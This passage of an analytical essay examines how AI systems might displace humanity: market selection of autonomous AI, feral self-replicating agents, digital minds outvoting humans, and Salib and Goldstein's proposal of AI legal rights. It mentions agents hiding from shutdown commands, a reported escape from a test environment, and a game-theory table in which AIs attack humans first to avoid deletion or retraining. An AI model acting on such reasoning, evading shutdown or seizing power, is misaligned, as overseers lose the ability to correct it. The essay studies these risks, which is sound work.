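Even perfectly domesticated AI systems could still displace humanity, because the buyers who select them might not choose what is good for humanity.

Imagine that every bank can choose between two AI loan officers. One refers 1 decision in 20 to a human manager, and the other decides everything itself and costs 10% less. Both are honest and obey the bank. The banks buy the cheaper one, because a bank that didn't would have to charge customers more than its rivals do. Human managers then disappear from lending, although no bank or AI aimed for that. If hospitals, newspapers and government departments make similar choices, humans lose most of their control over how society runs, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

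Boudry accepts that some people will breed AI for addictive or criminal purposes. He compares them with tobacco companies and says the harm comes from human aims, not blind evolution. He may be right about the cause, but human aims can still do great harm, as the many deaths from cigarettes show.

He also argues that having many selectors is safer than it sounds, because they want different things. Dog owners have produced both huskies and poodles, and no single type has taken over. This argument holds for traits on which tastes differ, but nearly all buyers of loan officers want low prices and fast work, so their choices favor the same traits.

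Markets reward some kinds of safety. Few people would buy an assistant that empties their bank account, and Boudry cites a claim by the writer Will Rinehart that competition has led companies to build better-aligned models. But Hendrycks believes competition has been eroding safety. His example is the move from IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could read, to systems that learn by themselves in ways their makers don't fully understand.

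Both could be right, since models may behave better in tests while becoming harder to inspect. Buyers also have a strong reason to avoid AI that harms them but a much weaker one to avoid AI that harms others, which is why Hendrycks compares selfish AI with companies that succeed by polluting.

### What escape from human direction would look like

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* holds that computers could replace humans only if they learned to replicate entirely without human help and got better at it. That is a fair test for a takeover by independent machines, but the banks in the example would not meet it.

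Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking earlier whether a system could "become a lineage". They would look at whether it can start new copies of itself, whether prompts, memories or tools carry over to the copies, and whether it can change what it passes on. They would also look for pressures that favour some versions over others, and for access to outside resources such as cloud computers. A system with all of these features could evolve, but people might still be directing it.

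If a harmful trait became more common over several generations while people were trying to remove it, that would be evidence that they had lost control of selection. Suppose a company deletes every agent it catches hiding from its shutdown command. If 1% of its running agents hide in one audit, 2% in the next and 4% in the one after, the first term of the Price equation, which measures selection, may be positive for a trait the company is selecting against. To find out, the company would need records of which agent came from which. If the hiding agents mostly descend from other hiding agents, and no person is secretly running them, the company has lost control of selection. If each new agent picks up the habit separately in training, the cause is the training.

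The sign of selection by buyers would be that a trait most people opposed, such as the absence of human managers, kept spreading because it was profitable, even though nothing had escaped.

An AI system that copies itself once, or breaks out of a test, doesn't meet this standard. A reader of Boudry's essay points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious loss of control, but it would be evidence of selection only if some variants had made more copies of themselves than others did because they evaded people. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

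They also discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an open ecosystem. In this system, coding agents rewrite themselves and an archive stores the promising versions. Boudry points out that humans set the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. This suggests that the system is still a form of selective breeding, though an unusually automated one.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice, and agrees they would be hard to eliminate. A clean-up that deletes 99% of them leaves the 1% that are best at avoiding clean-ups, and these could recover their old numbers in fewer than seven doublings. Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in the same way. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive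 their hosts to extinction.

Parasites usually spare their hosts because they need them. Feral programs on human-owned computers would likewise depend on people to repair the machines and keep the electricity on. Boudry mentions an exception, the large Ice Age animals that humans helped wipe out. He thinks the case doesn't apply to feral AIs, because those animals were no match for human intelligence, while feral AIs would face well-behaved AIs. But the hunters could also live on other food once the mammoths were gone, and agents capable of self-sufficient reproduction could similarly do without humans.

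## How equal votes and equal aid could displace humans

The taxes, payments and limits on copying suggested so far all depend on humans still casting the votes and receiving the money. But if the people from the facility are as decent as we are and can suffer as we do, it is hard to justify refusing them a vote, or aid when they are poor. If they get both on equal terms and keep multiplying, humans could lose their income and political control under rules that humans wrote and still think fair.

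### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He used them as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, since utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could really be like this. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can.

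The argument starts with copying digital minds, because a million happy people are easier to imagine than one life a million times better than the best human life. If each digital mind's interests count as much as a human's, a digital population that can grow very quickly will soon have more at stake than humanity does.

Digital minds may also need few resources, since they don't require food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so in a shortage, anyone trying to do the most good would send the energy to the digital minds.

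Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might also think thousands of times faster than we do. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year. The hardware would cost roughly 1,000 times as much, so this is no better per dollar than running 1,000 copies at normal speed. But the speed matters to people who think we should help those who already exist and that we have no reason to create more. A healthy, well-fed human can't do much with another billion dollars, but an existing digital mind could spend it on centuries of extra life within a year.

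Other routes to super-beneficiary status are easier to doubt because they depend more on what makes a life go well. Someone could design a mind that never tires of its pleasures, or one whose main wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a mind that never got bored might repeat one pleasure forever, which would not be a good life if good lives need balance.

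A strict utilitarian who accepted all this would have to give the digital minds everything and let humanity die out once it stopped being useful. Most people aren't strict utilitarians and think they're allowed to keep what they own. Shulman and Bostrom therefore turn to principles that are much more popular: welfare should be paid without discrimination, citizens should have equal political rights, and people should be free to reproduce.

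### Equal aid

Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and governments tax the proceeds and share out $80 trillion a year equally. Among 8 billion people, this comes to $10,000 each, which is enough for a human who needs $15 a day. If digital minds then multiply until there are 800 billion claimants, including the humans, each gets $100 a year, which covers a human's needs for less than a week.

The stipend would fall below $15 a day long before that, at about 14.6 billion claimants, when the newcomers would still be a minority. If 10,000 newcomers doubled their number every year, as in the fourth growth case, the number of claimants would reach that level in a little over 19 years.

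The newcomers might work and pay taxes, which would give governments more to share. But to keep everyone on $10,000, governments would need a hundred times as much money for a hundred times as many claimants. Minds whose wages had fallen to their running costs would have nothing left to tax, so the money would have to come from the owners of land and power stations.

Fairness may not require equal payments, though. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* compares paying humans more with paying disability benefits, which most people don't regard as discrimination against the able-bodied. If humans need more than digital minds do, a government could pay humans more without treating anyone as inferior.

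This is a good reply to the charge of discrimination, but a growing number of digital minds would still exhaust the money. Suppose a digital mind costs $100 a year to run, a human needs $5,475 a year ($15 a day), and the government pays each exactly that amount. The money then runs out at about 362 billion newcomers instead of 6.6 billion. If their number doubles every year, the money lasts only about six years longer.

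After that, there isn't enough aid for everyone. The $5,475 that keeps one human alive could instead keep about 55 digital minds running, so an official who valued every life equally would cut off aid to humans first.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that a universal basic income would require limits on reproduction in the short run. In a population of only humans, the need for such limits would take far longer to arise.

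### Equal votes

One person, one vote has the same weakness, and it gives people a reason to create new voters. Suppose a party in a country with 50 million human voters expects to lose by 51% to 49%, a gap of 1 million votes. If a copy of an AI costs $3 a day to run, the party can close the gap by running 1 million copies on election day for about $3 million. It can copy a mind that already agrees with its manifesto, so it doesn't have to bribe or threaten the copies.

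The other party would do the same. Once each side had added 1 billion voters, humans would cast about 2.4% of the votes, although every vote still counted equally.

A minimum voting age of 18 would slow this down, since a party would have to keep each copy running for 18 years, at a cost of about $20,000 per copy. But copies that work can cover that cost themselves, and the delay matters less to minds that don't age.

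Once the people from the facility are a majority, they will decide the tax rate and the size of the stipend, even if every election is fair. They could also repeal a law that reserved land for humans. Humans would then depend on the majority to treat them kindly, which it might well do.

The law professor Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagines an AI that announces it is self-aware, a claim nobody can disprove. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", and the only way it knows to procreate is to copy itself. Its copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and later to vote. Calo asks whether we would take away the right to copy or the right to take part in democracy.

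Some humans could support the request about Congress. A state's number of seats in the House of Representatives depends on its population, so if AIs were counted, a state might gain seats by building data centres.

In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo imagines an AI that makes 10 million copies of itself every second. At that rate, the copies would outnumber humanity in about 14 minutes. No real data centre could run them all, but a country could lose its human majority even at a tiny fraction of that speed. Calo faces the same choice as Bostrom and Shulman, who say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

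### Agar's case for not creating them

If the newcomers would have such strong claims, perhaps people shouldn't create them at all. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) reached this conclusion about "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. He was writing about enhanced humans, not AI.

Whether anything could have a higher moral status than a person is controversial. Agar reasons that we already recognise three levels of moral status, with rocks at the bottom, then animals such as sheep, then persons. Abilities like reasoning could improve far beyond ours, so he thinks there is probably at least one more level, though three levels is a fairly small sample to generalise from.

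Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. But humans carry out painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and he considers these permissible because humans have a higher moral status. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us. Our only complaint would be against whoever had created them, since nobody was obliged to create them. Agar writes that we can avoid creating their needs "by avoiding creating them".

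This last step also applies to artificial people who are merely our equals. Once they make up half the population, they have a fair claim to half the welfare budget, but they have no claim to it before they exist.

A couple might decide against a third child because it would need time and money that now go to the other two. Their reason seems perfectly good, even though the child would do nothing wrong by needing these things. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* objects that morally enhanced people are unlikely to cause morally impermissible harm, and that only such harm would give humans a reason to prevent them from existing. The couple's example suggests that the second claim is wrong.

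Douglas (2012) offers two better replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*. Agar predicts that humans would end up worse off because animals have fared badly alongside humans. But humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons always act justly, and justice might require them to compensate us.

The other reply is that the newcomers' good lives could outweigh our losses. Douglas imagines a godlike observer considering whether to add people to a world that has only animals. The animals' lives would get worse, but many of the people would live rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. However, the observer has nothing to lose, while humans deciding whether to create post-persons are in the animals' position. They may be entitled to give their own interests more weight than an outsider would.

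Shulman and Bostrom discuss another way to support Agar's conclusion, by claiming that morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people. They object that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that someone can regard creating happy people as morally neutral without accepting the strict version. This weaker claim is enough to support Agar's conclusion.

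*The perils of post persons* argues that the most important question is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice us, whatever their justification. That is a fair point about safety, but Agar's argument is meant to apply even if we can trust post-persons completely.

### The anti-natalist argument

Some utilitarians may have to conclude that people should create as many super-beneficiaries as possible. Conklin (2023) argues against this in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, borrowing from anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong.

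Conklin draws on a mild form of anti-natalism, which holds that people should have fewer children for now because a large population worsens climate change and so threatens humanity's survival. The same reasoning would apply to AI. Making chips takes rare metals, pollutes soil and water, and uses a great deal of energy. The hardware wears out, and a flood or wildfire can destroy it. If people felt obliged to keep making more super-beneficiaries, they would use up the resources those minds need to survive and damage the climate for everyone. Conklin concludes that we have an obligation not to create super-beneficiaries, and that it outweighs any obligation to create them.

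Unlike Agar's argument, this one appeals to the interests of the digital minds as well as ours. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they need little energy to run. If ten of them can live for a year on the energy a human uses in a month, someone worried about the climate has more reason to discourage a human birth than a digital copy.

Conklin answers that a smaller human population could live entirely on renewable resources, whereas digital minds would always need metals that will run out. But those metals would still be in the discarded machines, and Conklin's main reason for expecting recycling to fail is that humans have struggled to recycle even glass. Better recycling and cleaner power would weaken the argument considerably. The argument is a better case for creating fewer digital minds, or waiting to create them, than for never creating any.

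### Whether digital minds count, and how many times

The arguments about aid and votes assume that digital minds have interests. If consciousness requires living neurons, and only conscious beings have interests, then a digital mind has no claim to a stipend. This objection is weaker against the artificial humans in the facility example, whose brains might be much like ours.

In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects that we may soon have AI systems and be unable to settle whether they are persons. If we treat them as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we don't, we may do terrible wrongs to real persons. Science can't yet settle the question. *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?* (Horgan 2026) quotes Schwitzgebel's summary that some leading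 theories of consciousness imply we are on the verge of conscious AI, while others rule it out for anything like current systems.

Large numbers can also outweigh a lot of doubt about whether digital minds matter as much as humans. If 792 billion digital minds each have a 10% chance of mattering as much as a human, their expected claim equals that of about 79 billion humans. At a chance of about 1%, it would equal that of the 8 billion humans. Not everyone accepts this way of weighing doubts, and it doesn't help decide who can vote, since a person is either eligible or not.

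Even if digital minds count, a million copies of one mind might count as one person. That would make little difference to how much aid they should get. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so cutting the power to 1,000 suffering copies would matter about 1,000 times as much as cutting it to one, whether we call them one person or many.

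The objection is much stronger for votes. Copies made just before an election share every memory and opinion, so one vote between them seems about right. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, since they can be more alike than a person and her younger self. But copies become less alike as they live separate lives. If two copies of Hanson's contract lawyer have lived separately for 20 years, and one is now a judge while the other runs a trade union, giving them a single vote would be like giving one vote to a pair of identical twins. They became two voters at some point in those 20 years, but there is no obvious date when that happened.

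Minds that could also merge would make this worse. *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) describes a "fission/fusion monster" that splits into a million individuals, each of whom claims a vote and a cookie from the dole, then merges back into one well-fed individual. *Strange Intelligence*, a recent draft by Schwitzgebel, presents such beings as a counterpart to utility monsters, which cause trouble for people who add up well-being. Beings that split and merge cause trouble for people who hoped to avoid that problem by giving each individual equal rights.

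*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" inconsistently. They define it as an individual who uses resources very efficiently, but then offer rapid copying as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. A large group can have a large total claim even if none of its members is efficient. The post adds that they give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep than humans.

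The criticism is correct. If artificial people eat as much as we do and enjoy it no more, there is no reason to give a loaf of bread to one of them instead of to a human, so the case for giving them everything fails. But 800 billion equal claimants would still reduce the stipend to $100 and win every election.

### Favouring our own

People could accept that digital minds matter morally and still put humans first. Parents spend more on their own children than on other people's without thinking those children are worth less, and governments give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners.

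Ties like these justify unequal aid better than unequal votes. A father may buy shoes for his own daughter first, but he may not stop the neighbours' daughter from voting when she grows up. Humans can also have such ties to AIs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we may be closer to an AI we work with every day than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

They also warn that people have used similar claims of privilege, now discredited, to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals. They ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to racial supremacy. They think special protection for humans could still be defensible as a compromise, even if it left us only a tiny share of a vastly richer world, but they want anyone who supports it to examine this history closely first.

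Many white South Africans under apartheid opposed equal voting rights because the Black majority would outvote them. They were right that they would be outvoted, but that did not justify denying Black South Africans the vote. Humans who refused digital minds the vote for the same reason would have to identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

The speed of copying may be the most relevant difference from South Africa, where no party could have produced a million extra adult voters the night before an election. This is a reason to restrict copying, or the votes that people gain by it, but not to deny the vote to a digital mind that has lived in the country for 30 years and never copied itself.

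## Coexistence through trade and law

Even if artificial people could outvote us, they might leave us in peace and fairly comfortable if they had something to gain from us. Trade theory gives a reason to expect that they would, because even someone who is worse at every job usually has something worth selling.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI can produce either 10 units of food or 100 units of code in an hour, while a human can produce only 1 unit of either. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 units of code for each unit of food it grows, while the human gives up only 1. Because the human gives up less to produce food, the human has a comparative advantage in it.

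Both sides gain at any price between 1 and 10 units of code for a unit of food. At a price of 5, a human who spends an hour growing food can sell it for 5 units of code, five times what they could have written in that hour. The AI gets its food for 5 units of code instead of 10.

The trade can survive large improvements in the AI. If the AI becomes ten times faster at coding but no faster at farming, it gives up 100 units of code for each unit of food it grows, so it would offer a human up to that much code for a unit of food. If it becomes ten times faster at both, the range of exchange rates that benefit both sides stays the same. The human loses out if the AI improves only at farming. Once the AI can grow 100 units of food an hour, it gives up no more code per unit of food than the human does, and neither side gains from trading.

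In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than humans at repairing its own servers, but any computing power it uses to steer a repair robot is unavailable for finding primes, and there are always more primes to find. So it might hire humans to maintain the servers and pay them with, for example, the formula for a vaccine.

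### When a copy can use what the human needs

The food and code example assumes a fixed number of AIs. The usual examples of trade between countries make a similar assumption, which is harmless there because a country can't turn its neighbour's food into more workers of its own. But the resources that keep a human alive might instead be used to run another copy of an AI.

Suppose the land and energy that sustain a human for an hour could instead run one more copy for an hour. The human would use them to grow 1 unit of food, and the copy would grow 10. The copy's owner can therefore offer up to ten times as much for them as the human could earn from them, so a human who has to buy them goes without. The human could match the owner's offer only if the same resources ran the copy for six minutes or less, because the copy grows 1 unit of food in six minutes.

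A human can have a comparative advantage in producing food and still starve, so wages could fall to the cost of running an AI copy without contradicting the theory of trade.

Salib and Goldstein accept this and say the outcome depends on what AIs run short of. If AIs are short of chips, which humans don't need to live, they can hire humans cheaply and pay them in energy. If they are short of energy, they have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, making chips the scarce resource again. But a very capable AI could also make more chips, and every extra chip needs power. A chip shortage might protect humans for decades, but it is hard to see why it would last forever.

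Humans may also remain better than AI at a few jobs for longer than people expect. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate manual work and, more speculatively, jobs that AIs might prefer humans to do because the AIs learned their tastes from human writing. Such jobs could pay very well. As farms and factories became more efficient, their products got cheaper and a larger share of spending went to work whose efficiency grew more slowly. Spending could shift in the same way toward whatever AI does badly.

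### Trading with ants

Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks people are wrong about why we don't trade with ants, a comparison often used to doubt that an advanced AI would trade with us. Ants could do plenty of things we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks behind walls. She estimates that about $3 worth of sugar would feed a million ants for a day, and that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. We couldn't force ants to do this work, because about the only thing we can do to them is kill them.

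AI systems can talk to us, so the communication barrier that keeps us from trading with ants wouldn't apply to them. We can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return, and they may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. If we could get them to understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off.

Grace is probably right about ants, but her figures also give a reason why humans might do worse. The ants would get the cafeteria job because a million of them can live on $3 a day, whereas humans may cost more to support than an AI. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything we do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. We could still offer to get out of the way, but an AI that cared only about cost wouldn't pay more for that than it would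 cost to remove us.

### Contracts as a way out of war

Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, humans and AIs would each have a reason to attack first. Their argument concerns AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and want somewhat different things from their owners. An AI strong enough to take everything might not bother to trade. An AI is legally its owner's property, so a company that dislikes its goals can delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to disable humans first, and humans who expect that have an even stronger reason to shut it down.

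They describe the choice with a table of payoffs. In the table, "attack" means trying to defeat the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Humans do better by attacking either way, and the AIs can reason the same way about humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but any others ranked in the same order would give the same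 result.

Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help much, since they already expect humans to switch them off. They would also have little reason to trust a promise not to delete them, because humans might gain by breaking it later. A peace treaty has a similar problem, because if one side broke it and won, the other side would have no court left in which to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal if the buyer didn't deliver. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but they can keep trading, whereas a decisive attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

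This makes peace possible but not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000 instead of 0), so each side has to trust the other. If future trade is worth 5,001, keeping the peace is the better bet only if a side is more than 99.9% sure the other will too. If it is worth 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because a concession humans don't yet need to make is better evidence of their intentions.

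They leave out the fact that people usually value future gains less than present ones, and they say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace pays. But more trades won't always be enough. Suppose each trade is worth 0.1% less to a side than the one before. All its trades together are then worth

3 + 3 × 0.999 + 3 × 0.999² + … = 3/0.001 = 3,000

however long the trading continues, and a successful attack would bring 5,000. A 0.1% chance after each trade that humans will have nothing left to sell has the same effect. So the contracts keep the peace only while humans are likely to stay useful for a long time, and Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails if human labour and resources stop being worth paying for.

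### How much the weaker side can keep

War also destroys things that both sides want. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect to end up with 40%. If they agree to split everything equally instead, each gets 50%.

But a side that would probably lose can't demand an equal split. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning the same war, they could expect 76% of the resources from fighting it, and humans 4%. Both would still prefer a deal, but the humans' share could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. If the AIs were 99.9% sure of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the resources, humans could get at most about 1.1% from a deal.

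Barnett expects human wages to fall below subsistence eventually, but he is much less worried about humans ending up with a small share of the economy. He argues that war usually costs more than bargaining, and that even a small share of a vast economy can pay for a good life.

Humans could then be rich and still have almost no say in how the world is run. They would also need someone to keep protecting their share. AIs that traded with one another would want secure property too, and might worry that a court that let someone rob humans would let someone rob AIs next. However, people have often robbed a minority without much fear of being next.

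The people from the facility never planned a war. If both sides keep the peace, the newcomers can still buy the house next door, as they did in the original example.

### The right that AIs would not get

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should not have a right to reproduce, because AIs that copied themselves without oversight might soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. If the copies coordinated, they could become strong enough that contracts no longer gave them a reason to keep the peace.

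They would also deny AIs a right to self-improvement and any broad right to privacy, because AIs could use privacy to hide new abilities. They take no firm position on whether AIs should be allowed to vote.

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have legal duties. An AI might have to report what it uses its computing power for, and pay heavy damages if it invested in weapons or upgraded itself without human oversight. Such penalties can deter an AI only if it has money to lose, which is another reason they give for letting AIs own property. They accept that giving AIs rights could backfire. An AI might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become more powerful, and attack once it no longer needed humans or feared them. They think this is less likely than an early war if AIs had no rights, but humans would have no hope of winning the later war.

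So anyone who relies on their case for coexistence has to accept some limit on AI reproduction as part of it.

### When institutions stop needing people

Contracts are only useful if a court enforces them, and courts depend on the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without people. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence simply because the institutions depend on them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

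Governments get much of their tax revenue from people who work, so a government that neglects its schools will probably collect less in twenty years. They also need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials to apply the law, and ordinary people to obey it without constant force. If AI systems earned the taxable income, served as soldiers and police, and administered the law, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself.

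Something similar could happen in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to workers. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply people with coffee because people have wages to spend on it. If humans had a much smaller share of the money, businesses could earn more by supplying AI companies, and some supply chains that humans rely on might close.

This could happen without anyone wanting it, just as no bank wanted human managers to disappear from lending. A government might automate its army only because it fears a neighbour that already has. It could also happen if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues don't think building AI systems that follow instructions is enough.

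They describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are now but have little influence over the economy or the government. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs have outbid them for land and energy. Barnett mainly answers the concern about absolute disempowerment, since people living well on a small share of the economy could still be powerless.

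Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and paying everyone an income, would move the problem to the state. Citizens whose taxes used to pay for the government would instead depend on it for money, so power would shift from them to the government.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accepts the danger but gives welfare a larger role. It traces a path from capable AI, through its widespread use, to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford what they need. It concludes that much of the risk reduction would come late in that sequence, from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Reliable payments would let people who lost their jobs still afford what they need. Kulveit and colleagues could agree and still ask why the payments would stay reliable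 once recipients had nothing to withhold.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is a more critical response. It examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power.

That assumption is open to question. People who lose their jobs can vote for a party that promises to tax or restrict AI. Early on, governments would also still need most people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and countries to fear falling behind their rivals. They may be right, but tobacco companies, their example of such influence, eventually faced high taxes and advertising bans in many countries. That took decades, though, and smokers didn't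 become less able to vote in the meantime. Gradual disempowerment would be easiest to stop near the beginning, when people had lost the least and had the least reason to worry.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that rights can last without political power, so AIs might be safe under human governments. They point out that in the United States, non-citizens can't vote in federal elections and foreign companies have few political rights. Yet governments rarely tax either group so heavily that their property and contracts become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. If AIs ran the governments, humans would be in the foreigners' position, and the same incentive would protect humans only while they had something to offer in trade.

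### Groups that others outnumbered or stopped needing

Salib and Goldstein cite several findings that trade makes violence less likely. In India, cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 survey of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. Trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

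The Indian case is encouraging but may have limited relevance to AI. Muslim merchants in the medieval ports had connections across the Indian Ocean that their Hindu neighbours couldn't easily copy or seize. Humans who sell their skills to AIs may have no such protection, because the AIs could learn those skills and share them with every copy of themselves.

Even a group with valuable connections may not be safe. In Portugal, the Inquisition went after rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their property. This badly hurt Portuguese trade because a merchant in prison couldn't repay his debts, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. But the inquisitors kept the money, while the rest of the country bore most of the losses. Similarly, some AIs could gain from robbing humans even if their society as a whole lost by it.

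The evictions in the Scottish Highlands are a closer parallel to gradual disempowerment. Clan chiefs had kept many tenants partly because they needed fighting men. After a rebellion failed in 1746, the British government broke the clans' military power, and the chiefs became ordinary landlords. Many found that sheep farmers would pay more for the land than their tenants could, and over the next century landlords evicted thousands of families, mostly within the law.

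Unlike the Highland tenants, who didn't own their land, the Cherokee Nation in the American South had treaties with the United States that recognised its territory. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia's laws had no force there. But settlers wanted the land, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west. Thousands died. The Cherokee had legal rights and had often traded with their neighbours, but this didn't protect them once the majority wanted the land more than it valued trade or the law.

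Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Many Indigenous artists now use modern tools to produce more elaborate traditional work and reach more people than before, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

They also point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, they can more easily ignore what their citizens want. But in Qatar, where citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population and foreigners do most of the work, the citizens are among the richest people in the world. Humanity might do just as well with artificial workers. But Qatar's rulers rarely grant citizenship to foreigners and can send them home. If the people from the facility had equal votes, or couldn't be made to leave, humans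 would lose the control that keeps Qataris secure.

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with a generous welfare state. Its democratic institutions were already strong, which suggests that people who control their government before such wealth arrives can keep that control as the government grows less dependent on their taxes. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens to work and serve in its army.

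Retired people are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues. Most no longer work and armies don't recruit them, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on their pensions and health care. They can vote, but they also have support from younger people, who have parents and expect to be old one day. An ageless majority might still pay for human pensions out of affection or fairness, but its members would not expect to need pensions themselves.

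## Coexistence through different needs

Humans would not have to rely on AIs' affection if AIs wanted almost nothing that humans want. An AI doesn't eat, drink or breathe. It needs chips, which humans can live without, as well as electricity and a way to get rid of heat. If their needs overlap little enough, humans and AIs might share the Earth as easily as cows and owls share a field.

The needs of humans and artificial people overlap somewhat, because wheat and solar panels both need sunny land. Ecologists use a pair of equations from the 1920s to work out how much two populations' needs can overlap if both are to survive.

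### The competition equations

For humans and AIs, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations are:

dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + aA)/K_H)

dA/dt = r_A × A × (1 − (A + bH)/K_A)

- H and A are the numbers of humans and AIs, and dH/dt and dA/dt are the rates at which those numbers change.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which each population would grow if it had plenty of room.
- K_H and K_A are the carrying capacities, meaning the largest number of each that the Earth could support without the other.
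- a measures how much one AI crowds humans, compared with one extra human. If a is 0.001, a thousand AIs take up as much of the humans' room as one more human would.
- b measures how much one human crowds AIs, compared with one extra AI.

The large bracket gives the share of room still free. When H + aA reaches K_H, the bracket in the first equation is zero and human numbers stop growing, and when H + aA exceeds K_H, they fall.

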